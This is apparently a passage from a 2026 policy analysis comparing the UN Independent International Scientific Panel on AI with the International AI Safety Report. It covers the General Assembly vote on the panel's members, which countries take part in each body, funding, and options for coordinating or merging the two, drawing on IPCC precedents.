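The General Assembly created the UN Panel by consensus, but it appointed the members by a recorded vote on 12 February 2026 because the United States asked for one. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026), 117 states voted in favour. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour alongside Russia and China, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*.

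The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, said she objected "with sovereignty in mind". She called the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", and urged the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian assistance. She said it should not "attempt to regulate or stifle" technologies that would determine economic and strategic competition in this century. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) also quotes her as saying that "AI governance is not a matter for the UN to dictate".

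Very little of this concerns science. The UN Panel cannot regulate anything, and its members make no recommendations. Lovelace was arguing against a UN role in governing AI, and she targeted the panel because it supplies the evidence for the Global Dialogue. A government that simply preferred the Safety Report could have argued that a good assessment already existed, but Lovelace did not make that argument in the published accounts of her statement.

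Ukraine abstained for a different reason. Its representative supported the creation of the panel but had "serious reservations" about the Russian expert, who he said had close links with Russian institutions and helped to manage a leading state-owned bank. Ukraine also joined the European Union's statement welcoming the panel that day. The UN's account gives no reason for Paraguay's or Tunisia's vote.

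Several supporters were annoyed that there was a vote at all. Mexico's representative regretted the vote, as did Uruguay's, speaking for the Group of 77 and China (G77). In its *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), the G77 welcomed the Secretary-General's list and recalled that it had always wanted a transparent and merit-based selection.

According to the United Nations, the representative of Britain, which sponsors the Safety Report, spoke about what would make people trust the UN Panel instead of defending Britain's own project. He urged the panel's new members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. These demands suggest that Britain expected to use the panel's work.

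### Who takes part in which assessment

The United States had supported the Safety Report a year earlier. In January 2025, the UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit* listed the United States among the 30 countries that had nominated experts. The country is not among the 29 listed as nominating reviewers for the 2026 edition. When that edition came out on 3 February 2026, Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier drafts but had declined to back the final version.

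Nobody has established why the United States turned down the Safety Report, and the US Department of Commerce, which the 2025 edition had listed, gave no explanation. The US government may have disliked the content, or it may have been withdrawing from international commitments in general, since it had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January. A general withdrawal fits the dates better, because the United States turned down both assessments within ten days. If it had been playing one against the other, it would have promoted one of them.

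American researchers stayed in both bodies. Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer, a retired linguist from the University of Colorado, sit on the UN Panel. Bengio and colleagues list 33 writers for the 2026 Safety Report, nine of whom work at American universities. Both bodies therefore have American expertise, but not the backing of the US government, which has more influence than any other government over the companies they write about.

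The table shows how the four states that did not support the appointments, along with Russia and China, relate to the two bodies.

| Country | Nominated a reviewer for the 2026 Safety Report | Nationals on the UN Panel | Vote on the UN Panel's members |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No (it did in 2025) | 2 | Against |
| Paraguay | No | 0 | Against |
| Tunisia | No | 0 | Abstained |
| Ukraine | Yes | 0 | Abstained |
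| Russia | No | 1 | In favour |
| China | Yes | 2 | In favour |

Ukraine wanted the panel to exist and abstained because it objected to one person, so Russia and Ukraine seem to be only partly a case of enemies choosing different bodies. China takes part in both, although it has the most reason to resent a project that grew out of a British summit.

The full lists overlap heavily:

| Takes part in | Countries |
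|---|---|
| Both (20) | Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, France, Germany, India, Israel, Italy, Japan, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom |
| Safety Report only (9) | Indonesia, Ireland, Kenya, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland, Ukraine |
| UN Panel only (17) | Austria, Belgium, Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Egypt, Ethiopia, Finland, Iran, Latvia, Pakistan, Poland, Russia, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Senegal, South Africa, Uganda, the United States |

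Five of the 17 countries in the last row belong to the European Union, which has its own nominee on the Safety Report's Expert Advisory Panel. African countries are the largest group among the other 12. Eight African countries have a national on the UN Panel, and three nominated a reviewer for the Safety Report.

These lists measure different things. A government chooses its Safety Report nominee, whereas a UN Panel member serves in a personal capacity and may come from a country whose government opposes the Panel, as Kumar and Palmer do. The vote on the Panel's members is a better guide to what governments want. None of the 29 countries that nominated Safety Report reviewers voted against the members, and 12 backed the EU's statement of welcome, either as EU members or by joining the statement.

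The Safety Report has so far had a net loss of one nominating country, the United States, which did not leave to join the UN Panel. But Bengio's team settled the 2026 list of nominating countries before the UN Panel had any members, so the next edition will be the first real test of whether governments think one assessment is enough.

### Rival claims to be first

Scientific authority here means being the source officials use when they need a fact that nobody present will dispute. Supporters of each project have claimed this authority for it. In January 2025, the UK government promised that the Safety Report would become "the global handbook on AI safety" and described it as the first comprehensive, shared scientific understanding of advanced AI and its risks.

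In February 2026, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said the UN Panel would provide "what's been missing — rigorous, independent scientific insight". This took no account of the Safety Report, whose second edition had come out that month with advice from one of his own under-secretaries-general. At the launch of the Preliminary Report in July, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), Guterres called the panel "the first global, fully independent scientific body" of its kind and hoped it would be an "authoritative reference point".

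Whether the UN Panel is the first global body of its kind depends on what "global" means. The Safety Report's interim edition came out more than two years before the UN Panel's Preliminary Report, and experts from every inhabited continent contributed to the Safety Report series. But only the UN Panel has members appointed by the General Assembly.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives three reasons for its distinct position: the UN is the foremost forum for risks that cross borders on this scale; the panel is the only standing UN mechanism with a mandate for regular scientific assessment of AI; and that mandate is scientific, not political. The third reason applies equally to the Safety Report, and the second, though true, is about the UN's own structure. The remaining reason, the UN's standing as a forum, is an argument about legitimacy and doesn't show that the panel's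 science is better.

The members described other assessments as "valuable but limited", which is only partly true of the Safety Report. Its subject is deliberately limited, but its geographical reach is wide for a nationally sponsored project, though far from universal.

Bengio described the Safety Report as "the most rigorous assessment" available before the UN Panel had met, so the description was less of a challenge to the UN than it may now seem. The Safety Report is still more rigorous than the Preliminary Report if rigour means outside review and detailed treatment of the evidence. Bengio has endorsed both bodies' claims, as chair of the Safety Report and co-chair of the UN Panel, so the claims look more like publicity for each body than a dispute between scientists.

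The two claims could both be correct, because one is about membership and the other is about method. But a delegate who hears that the UN has produced the first global assessment has no reason to look for an earlier one, and so may miss the International AI Safety Report's fuller account of how to manage AI's risks.

### Who cites which report

Authority also depends on how readers use the two bodies' reports. Diplomats and rule-makers seem to use them differently, but the evidence is thin because the Preliminary Report is only five months old.

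The declaration that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published after the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi mentions neither the Safety Report nor the UN Panel. The Safety Report's omission is surprising because India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, contributed a foreword to it, and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote in another that the summit would showcase it. The declaration welcomes or takes note of about nine voluntary schemes, including a charter on wider access to AI and a playbook for training workers. On risk, the governments agreed only that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", and did not say who might do this work.

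Ninety countries endorsed that text, among them the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine and Paraguay. The United States had declined to back the Safety Report 16 days before the summit's leaders met, and had voted against the UN Panel a week before they met. It might not have signed a text that praised either one. India's priorities, access and development, could also explain why the text left both out. In either case, the UN Panel did not replace the Safety Report in the text.

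EU diplomats have shown more of a preference, and theirs is the clearest case of a supporter of both projects asking one to do the other's work. The *EU Statement* (2026), delivered when the UN Panel's co-chairs briefed the General Assembly in June, suggests nine thematic briefs. Four would cover subjects that the Safety Report also covers: recent developments in AI, the labour market, cybersecurity, and malicious use by non-state actors. A brief on recent developments would do much the same job as a Key Update. The EU has a nominee on the Safety Report's advisory panel, so its diplomats almost certainly knew of the overlap, but they did not mention the Safety Report by name.

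The UN Panel had the formal role at the Global Dialogue in July, where its co-chairs presented their report in plenary. Delegations from 163 countries attended, including more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Recurring themes included gaps in access to AI, capacity, human rights and children. The Preliminary Report covers all of these, but the 2026 Safety Report covers most of them only in passing.

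Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the organisers of the Dialogue received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, and most other groups put safety first. The Safety Report may therefore interest many people outside foreign ministries who took part in the UN process.

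Tanner and colleagues also summarise a discussion among officials and experts on 23 July, held under a rule against naming speakers. Participants saw growing agreement about AI's risks across international forums and put it down partly to major reports, including these two, which cover many of the same issues. Some also thought the Preliminary Report had given the UN, which had previously concentrated on capacity, a diagnosis of safety and security problems.

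When participants discussed laws, they mentioned only the Safety Report. They said that California's rules on reporting AI incidents draw on it and on a report the state commissioned, and that the Safety Report's division of risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks appears in Chinese AI law. These accounts are second-hand, and the comparison is unfair to the UN Panel because its first report came out after California's law had taken effect. But they show that a report without universal membership can influence law in two countries that often disagree.

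Chinese commentary on the UN's work doesn't always acknowledge that influence. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) praises the Preliminary Report for moving the debate from competing opinions towards shared evidence. It describes the earlier discussion as scattered across company reports, national regulations, technical standards and academic papers. It doesn't mention the Safety Report, although China had nominated a reviewer for that report. The article's tone is proud when it discusses the panel's two Chinese members and the Preliminary Report's attention to Chinese open models. A country may find an assessment more authoritative when its own experts and models feature in it.

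### Who pays

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American philanthropy. Its secretariat thanks them for "financial and in-kind contributions" and says the panel could not have done its work without them, but does not give the amounts. Some of Spain's help was presumably in kind, since it had offered in February to host the first in-person meeting, which took place in Madrid.

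The British government pays for the Safety Report's secretariat through its technology department and the AI Security Institute, and Mila contributes staff. The 2026 edition (Bengio et al.) lists no outside donors in its acknowledgements and gives no budget.

No funder is named for both projects. Britain is not among the UN Panel's donors, and Germany, Japan and Spain support the Safety Report only by nominating reviewers, which costs them little. Nothing in these lists suggests that any government or foundation has moved money from one project to the other, but the lists are weak evidence. Each covers a single report and gives no amounts, so an outsider could not tell if Britain had cut back the Safety Report's secretariat, or if a donor had turned down a request from Bengio's team because it was already paying the UN.

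The UN Panel probably competes for money more with other parts of the UN than with the International AI Safety Report. Oweke described the rivalry over mandates and donations within the UN for the Council on Foreign Relations. An aid ministry in Berlin or Tokyo is more likely to weigh a grant to the Panel against a UNESCO or ITU project than against the salaries of civil servants in London. Guterres has also proposed a Global Fund on AI to help poorer countries build capacity, which would presumably need many of the same donors.

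The Fudan University article raises a different worry about the money, which is that all the government donors are rich countries, as is common for projects meant to serve the global South. It says their support should bring shared ownership as well as "the input of agendas". There is no sign that donors influenced the text. But the UN Panel's main claim to an advantage over the Safety Report is that the Panel belongs to every country, and that claim would be stronger if some of the money came from Brazil, India or the Gulf states.

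The two bodies could still compete directly for money if Britain hands the Safety Report to an international host. The new host would have to raise funds, most likely from the wealthy, mid-sized countries that already fund the UN Panel.

### The states and forums behind them

Many efforts to lead on AI were under way in the summer of 2026, but few had much to do with either assessment. Tanner and colleagues describe two opposing ones. Pax Silica, a US initiative to secure supply chains for chips and minerals, had 24 signatories after its June summit. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wants to base in Shanghai. No Western countries and few African ones signed. Participants in the July discussion feared that the two initiatives would together encourage governments to see AI as a contest between two camps.

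Neither assessment belongs to one of those camps. China supports both, and the United States has kept its distance from both but stayed in contact. An adviser from the White House science office spoke at the Global Dialogue in July, five months after her government had called it an overreach. She stressed AI adoption, economic growth and individual liberty.

A third series of reports stems more directly from this wider contest. The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, published the first report in a planned annual series, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), in November. The report covers many of the same topics as the Safety Report and, like the UN Panel, leaves out military AI. Companies including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei contributed to it.

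The Chinese-led series also assesses how ready 24 countries are to govern frontier AI and proposes joint mechanisms for evaluation and verification, both of which the other two avoid. It finds that fewer than 30% of the countries have stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. It gives the most urgent attention to crime, misinformation and failures of critical systems, and treats catastrophic risks as poorly understood and in need of early study.

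Its foreword and executive summary mention neither the Safety Report nor the UN Panel, but some of the same people worked on both it and the Safety Report. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University, one of the project's three leaders, informally reviewed the 2026 Safety Report. Malcolm Murray of the research organisation SaferAI, a contributor, led a chapter of that report. Specialists evidently move between these projects more easily than governments do.

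The two bodies may end up competing because the forums they report to are insecure. The Oxford Martin School's *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) notes that the AI summits have hosts lined up through 2028 but still rely on informal arrangements, an improvised secretariat and the host's preferred agenda. The Global Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in May 2027, while the UN Panel's members serve until February 2029. If governments let the Dialogue lapse, the panel would need another place to present its findings, and the summits would be an obvious choice. The two assessments would then compete for the same ministers' attention at the same meeting.

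## Could the two be merged or formally linked?

Bengio's team and the UN Panel could agree in writing on definitions and dates without asking the General Assembly. A merger would need decisions from the Assembly and the British government, and nobody appears to have formally proposed one. Either step depends on the Safety Report continuing, which no government has publicly guaranteed.

### The search for a host

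In January 2025 the British government announced on the web page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025* that it would run the Safety Report's secretariat until it and the participating countries agreed on a "suitable long-term international home". It also confirmed Bengio as chair, but only for 2025. As of early December 2026, no host appears to have come forward, and neither Britain nor Bengio's team appears to have announced a third edition.

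The evidence that there will be another edition is indirect. British officials have withdrawn the 2025 edition from the government's website and now send readers to the report's own site, where they say "future reports" will appear. In his foreword to the second edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), AI minister Kanishka Narayan writes that Britain "remains committed" to strengthening international partnerships and scientific collaboration, but he does not promise another edition.

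A month after the second edition of the Safety Report came out, a member of the House of Lords asked about Britain's role in international AI safety governance. Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government, described the AI Security Institute's agreements with its American and Singaporean counterparts and its work with other countries on testing AI (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). She did not mention the Safety Report, which is odd because the institute runs the report's secretariat.

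It is also unclear which ministry would pay for a third edition. The second edition directs questions to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. By September, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was addressing a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), to Narayan at the Cabinet Office and a new department for business, innovation, science and trade. Narayan, a minister who has publicly endorsed the Safety Report, has gained influence because he now attends Cabinet.

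Pouget and colleagues considered three possible hosts for the Safety Report in 2024. The network of AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, would be the easiest to arrange because Britain's institute coordinates it. But Britain's role also means the move would do little for governments that see the report as a British project.

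The next AI summit is in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). Bengio's team published both full editions of the International AI Safety Report about two weeks before a summit. The press release for the second, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), said the report's findings would inform the discussions in India. A third edition on the same schedule would come out in early June 2027.

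There is still a little time for that. The planning phase for the second edition ran from February to July 2025, and the team then had about six months to write it and have it reviewed. Writers who start in December could finish by June if planning has already gone on in private. Otherwise, they would have to plan and write in half the time they had before.

### A plan to bring frontier risks inside the UN

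The most detailed plan for combining the two efforts is *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), which dates from April 2025, when diplomats were still negotiating the UN resolution. It responded to the first draft of the resolution, dated 19 March. That draft provided for a committee of 20 experts and an advisory committee of 40 people elected by the General Assembly, but it did not say what the working groups would do.

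The three researchers, all with posts at Oxford, proposed four working groups, one each on AI capabilities and risks, AI's impacts, access to AI, and the Sustainable Development Goals. Each group would have 15 to 20 outside specialists, at most three of them with industry ties. An Expert Committee of 15 to 20 scientists with no direct ties to industry or government would appoint the specialists, provide a chair for each group and write the annual report. An Advisory Council of 40 member states would sit above the scientists.

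The group on capabilities and risks would have covered misuse, malfunctions and loss of control. One of its main tasks would have been to agree on a definition of risk and suggest thresholds for judging how dangerous a system is. It would have met every two weeks and reported every six months, with extra reports on urgent subjects. Its specialists could have published a preliminary draft as soon as they agreed on it, without a vote by any government.

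Governments would have voted only on the annual report. Any state on the council could have added a dissenting footnote, but changing the experts' wording would have taken a two-thirds majority, or 27 votes if all 40 states took part. This arrangement was meant to solve within one organisation the problem that had led Pouget and colleagues to recommend two. Specialists could have reported quickly on frontier risks, and governments would still have had a say in the document that carried the UN's authority.

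Morse and colleagues also proposed a link to the Safety Report. Each working group would have had an organisation as vice-chair, and they suggested that the British institute, acting on behalf of the wider network, take that role in the group on capabilities and risks. They said this would "ensure harmony between the two processes" and make it easier to integrate the two reports "if so desired". The group could also have timed its publications for the AI summits.

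They suggested UN agencies for the other three groups, so the British institute would have been the only national body among the vice-chairs. Lloyd told the Lords that the institute works "particularly closely" with Britain's security partners. Russia, which insists that the UN Panel keep to non-military AI, would probably have objected to giving such a body a leading role, and other states might have objected too.

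The General Assembly adopted little of this design.

| | Proposal of April 2025 | UN Panel as created |
|---|---|---|
| Role of governments | A council of 40 states approves the experts and the annual report | The General Assembly appoints the members and does not approve the report |
| Who writes | A committee of 15 to 20, plus 60 to 80 outside specialists | 40 members |
| Working groups | Four, named in the resolution | Seven, which the members set up themselves |
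| Ties to industry | Barred from the committee, limited in the working groups | Allowed, if members disclose them |
| British institute | Vice-chair of the group on capabilities and risks | No role |
| Advice from companies and civil society | Two standing advisory councils | No standing councils |

Without the council of states, the UN Panel's members are more independent than they would have been under the Oxford plan. But losing the outside specialists left them short of people. Morse and colleagues had doubted that one committee could staff every working group, write special reports and produce an annual report within a year. The UN Panel's 40 members had to staff seven groups and write a report in three months, and they covered biological misuse and loss of control only thinly, which suggests that the doubt was justified.

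They also divided the subject differently. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists capabilities under AI science and security in the same domain as the environment. The Oxford plan would have kept capabilities and risks together, but it would still have split up the Safety Report's material by putting labour markets in the group on impacts.

### Possible arrangements

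The governments and experts involved could still choose among several degrees of connection.

| Arrangement | Who would have to agree | Does Resolution 79/325 allow it? | Published proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal coordination | Individual members and writers | Yes | None needed; it is current practice |
| Written agreement on scope and calendar | The Safety Report's chair and secretariat, and the UN Panel's members | Probably, if the UN Panel still covers risks | A 2024 proposal for a memorandum, but not for a joint calendar |
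| Safety Report as technical input to the UN Panel | The same people | Yes, if the members keep control of their own text | Morse and colleagues, in part |
| Safety Report team as a UN working group | The General Assembly and the British government | Probably not without an amendment | Morse and colleagues, in part |
| Full merger | The General Assembly and the British government | Not without an amendment, if the Safety Report's team is to keep its role | None |

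### Informal coordination

The two groups currently coordinate by reading each other's publications, sharing a few experts and consulting informally. The resolution lets the UN Panel's members consult outsiders in this way, and Mila expects them to keep building their evidence through contact with the scientific community. A member who wants to understand a finding in the Safety Report can ask Stephen Clare or Carina Prunkl, its lead writers.

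Linking the projects through people who work on both takes almost no resources, and neither group can delay the other. Governments can support one project without committing to the other. But the link depends heavily on Bengio. If someone else chaired the Safety Report's third edition and he left the project altogether, the only remaining people known to have worked on both its last edition and the UN Panel's report would be three reviewers.

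The 2027 calendar is a more immediate problem. In 2026 the Safety Report came out five months before the Preliminary Report, so the UN Panel's members could read and cite it. In 2027 the UN Panel has to present its findings at the second Global Dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The Geneva summit follows seven weeks later.

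If Bengio's team again stopped collecting evidence about two months before publication, its cut-off for a June edition would fall in early April. The UN Panel's report might not be out by then, and the Panel would have finished its own text before the Safety Report appeared. The two groups would be reviewing the same research during the same months without being able to use each other's finished work. Informal contact could prevent some contradictions, but only if confidentiality rules let members discuss unpublished drafts.

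### A written agreement on scope and calendar

A short written agreement could deal with this. Bengio's team could publish a Key Update on frontier capabilities early in 2027, in time for the UN Panel to use it, and the full edition in June. In later years the two groups could space out their main reports, although the Safety Report's timing would still depend on the summit dates. The agreement could also set shared definitions, starting with loss of control. Nobody appears to have publicly proposed such a calendar. The nearest published idea is the memorandum of understanding that Pouget and colleagues suggested in a 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper.

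The Safety Report's chair already decides its scope, and the British government would have to accept the dates because it runs most of the secretariat. The UN panel's members could adopt the agreement by their usual broad consensus, since the resolution leaves their working methods largely to them. They may not be able to sign a formal memorandum in their own name, but an exchange of letters would avoid that problem.

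Bengio could not credibly sign for both sides, but Maria Ressa could sign for the UN Panel while he signed for the Safety Report.

The agreement could not remove frontier risks from the UN Panel's remit, because the General Assembly asked the Panel to assess AI's risks as well as its opportunities and impacts. But the agreement could set how deeply each report covers a subject. The UN Panel might give two pages to biological misuse, refer readers to the Safety Report for more detail, and use the space this frees for subjects such as the environment.

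A strict division of topics would slow the groups' response to new events. Had they reserved loss of control for the Safety Report, the UN Panel might not have written its September brief on the Hugging Face incident. Bengio and colleagues argued that the field moves too fast for a single annual report, so the agreement should leave both groups free to publish short pieces on anything urgent. The UN Panel's members would probably insist on that freedom. When the Panel announced the brief, it suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, and few UN members would leave that subject to a secretariat in London.

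Governments would be unlikely to withdraw their support, since none would have to leave either project. Some might still object to a formal link between the UN and a report that most governments had no part in.

### The climate and biodiversity workshop

The IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart, IPBES, have shown how two assessment bodies can work together on a problem while staying separate. Scientists in both fields had long known that climate policy could damage nature and that damaged ecosystems could worsen warming, but the two bodies reported to separate intergovernmental meetings on different schedules. In December 2020 they held their first joint workshop, online over four days.

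The two bodies assembled a steering committee of 12 scientists, which chose 50 experts to take part. In June 2021 the participants published a peer-reviewed report in which they warned, among other things, that planting bioenergy crops across very large areas could harm biodiversity even where it helped the climate. Neither body had to approve the text, and the report carried a notice that co-sponsorship did not imply endorsement by either. The scientists therefore avoided negotiating the text line by line with governments, but the report was less authoritative as a result.

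The two AI groups could copy this in a few months. A joint workshop on loss of control, which no one appears to have proposed, could bring together the people who wrote the two definitions. Each group would then decide whether to adopt the result.

The IPCC-IPBES workshop is a better precedent for handling a single disputed topic than for the whole relationship. The subjects of the IPCC and IPBES are largely different, and their workshop dealt with the areas where they overlap. The two AI groups cover much of the same subject, so a workshop could make their findings easier to compare but would not reduce the overlap between them. It could be an inexpensive way to test whether they can agree on anything more.

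### The Safety Report inside the UN Panel

A closer link would make the Safety Report the UN Panel's main source on frontier AI. In the lighter version of this arrangement, Bengio's team would write its report as before, and the Panel's members would examine it, summarise it in their own words and say where they disagreed. This would bring the Safety Report's findings to all 193 UN member states. It would also give the Panel a detailed account of safeguards and biological misuse, which its members have not had time to write.

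The UN Panel could reuse most of the second edition without asking permission, because the British government has released it under the Open Government Licence, which lets anyone copy and adapt the text if they credit the source. The Panel could, for example, print the chapter on technical safeguards as an annex to its 2027 report. The obstacles are political. Pouget and colleagues warned in 2024 that states with no part in an outside report might reject a UN account based on it. Panel members who adopted a chapter without checking it would also add nothing to the evidence.

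In the fuller version, the Safety Report's writers would become a working group of the UN Panel, much as Morse and colleagues imagined. This would be difficult under the resolution, which creates a panel of 40 members and gives outside experts only an informal role. Giving a group of outsiders authority over part of the text would probably require an amendment. The team would also have to shrink, because the 2026 edition had 33 writers besides the chair and the Oxford plan capped a working group at 20 specialists.

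The writers would lose some independence even if no government interfered, because they would have to persuade 40 members from many disciplines, most of whom do not specialise in frontier risks. Morse and colleagues tried to prevent this by letting the working groups publish drafts under their own names and asking them to include every credible position. The UN Panel could adopt both rules for its existing groups without going back to the General Assembly.

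The military exclusion would be harder to work around. A UN working group would have to decide whether it could still discuss cyber operations by state-associated groups, as the International AI Safety Report does. Any member state could contest that decision when the co-chairs next briefed the Assembly.

### Full merger

In a full merger, one body would write one assessment. In practice, the Safety Report would close and the UN Panel would take over its work, because the General Assembly would not hand its panel to Britain.

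The Assembly could discuss a merger or formal link in 2027. In October 2026 its president appointed the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea to co-chair the second Global Dialogue. The Center on International Cooperation explains that they must also consult governments on priorities for AI governance, and that these consultations will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. The previous co-chairs found that governments still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", so a quick agreement on a merger looks unlikely.

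The Assembly would have trouble adding the Safety Report's team to the UN Panel even if it wanted to. All 40 seats are taken until February 2029, and the United States already has the two members that the nationality limit allows. American citizens on the writing team could join only if the Assembly changed the rule or an American member left. Without them, the Panel would lack many of the people who know the Safety Report's subject best.

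A single report would end the conflicting definitions, and experts who now review two sets of drafts would have only one to review. It could also save the cost of a 14-person secretariat. But Britain is not among the UN Panel's donors and would not have to give the Panel the money it saved. The AI Security Institute staff who run the secretariat would presumably go back to other work.

A single report would be more vulnerable than two, though not necessarily slower, since the UN Panel published within four months of its first meeting. If the General Assembly narrowed the UN Panel's terms in 2027, or let them lapse, governments would have no other regular assessment on this scale. Readers would also have no second team's findings to compare with the report's.

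In a merger, Kenya, Indonesia and seven other countries could lose their most direct role in the science, because they nominated reviewers for the 2026 Safety Report but have no national on the UN Panel. The United States backs neither body, so a merger would lose no formal American support at present. But it would make it harder for a later administration to resume support for an international assessment without accepting a UN role in AI.

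### How an earlier expert group faded away

Two bodies can be reduced to one without a formal merger. The Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases came out of a 1985 scientific conference in Villach, Austria. The World Meteorological Organization, the UN Environment Programme and the International Council of Scientific Unions set up the group, which had seven members and little money. Its scientists reviewed research on global warming and helped bring it to politicians' attention.

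In 1988 two of those three sponsors, the meteorological organisation and the environment programme, founded the IPCC. Several governments, notably the United States, had wanted an assessment that involved officials, and the advisory group was a handful of independent scientists. Bert Bolin, a Swedish meteorologist and member of the advisory group, became the IPCC's first chair. By the time the advisory group last met, in 1990, it had lost money and attention to the larger IPCC and had no clear purpose.

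The climate case clearly resembles the AI case. A small group led by scientists came first, the UN system then created a larger one with much wider membership, and a leading figure from the first took charge of the second. But the larger body may not do everything the smaller one did. In 1990 one of the advisory group's working groups suggested 2°C as an upper limit on warming, beyond which the risk of serious damage would rise rapidly. The IPCC, which avoids prescribing policy, has never set such a target. If the Safety Report faded as the advisory group did, governments might lose its forecasts and scenarios for AI up to 2030, which the UN panel's 40 members would find it hard to agree on.

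But the Safety Report is in a stronger position than the advisory group was. It has published two full editions, and it has a larger staff and reviewers from 29 governments. The state that sponsors it has not moved its money to the UN. The IPCC also gave governments a say in approving its text, which they badly wanted and which the UN Panel does not offer.

The precedent therefore works best as a warning about neglect. Britain could end the Safety Report without an announcement by not commissioning a third edition, and most governments would then turn to the UN Panel because it was the only one still reporting. British ministers would need to settle on a chair and a budget by about the end of 2026 to have a third edition ready for Geneva.
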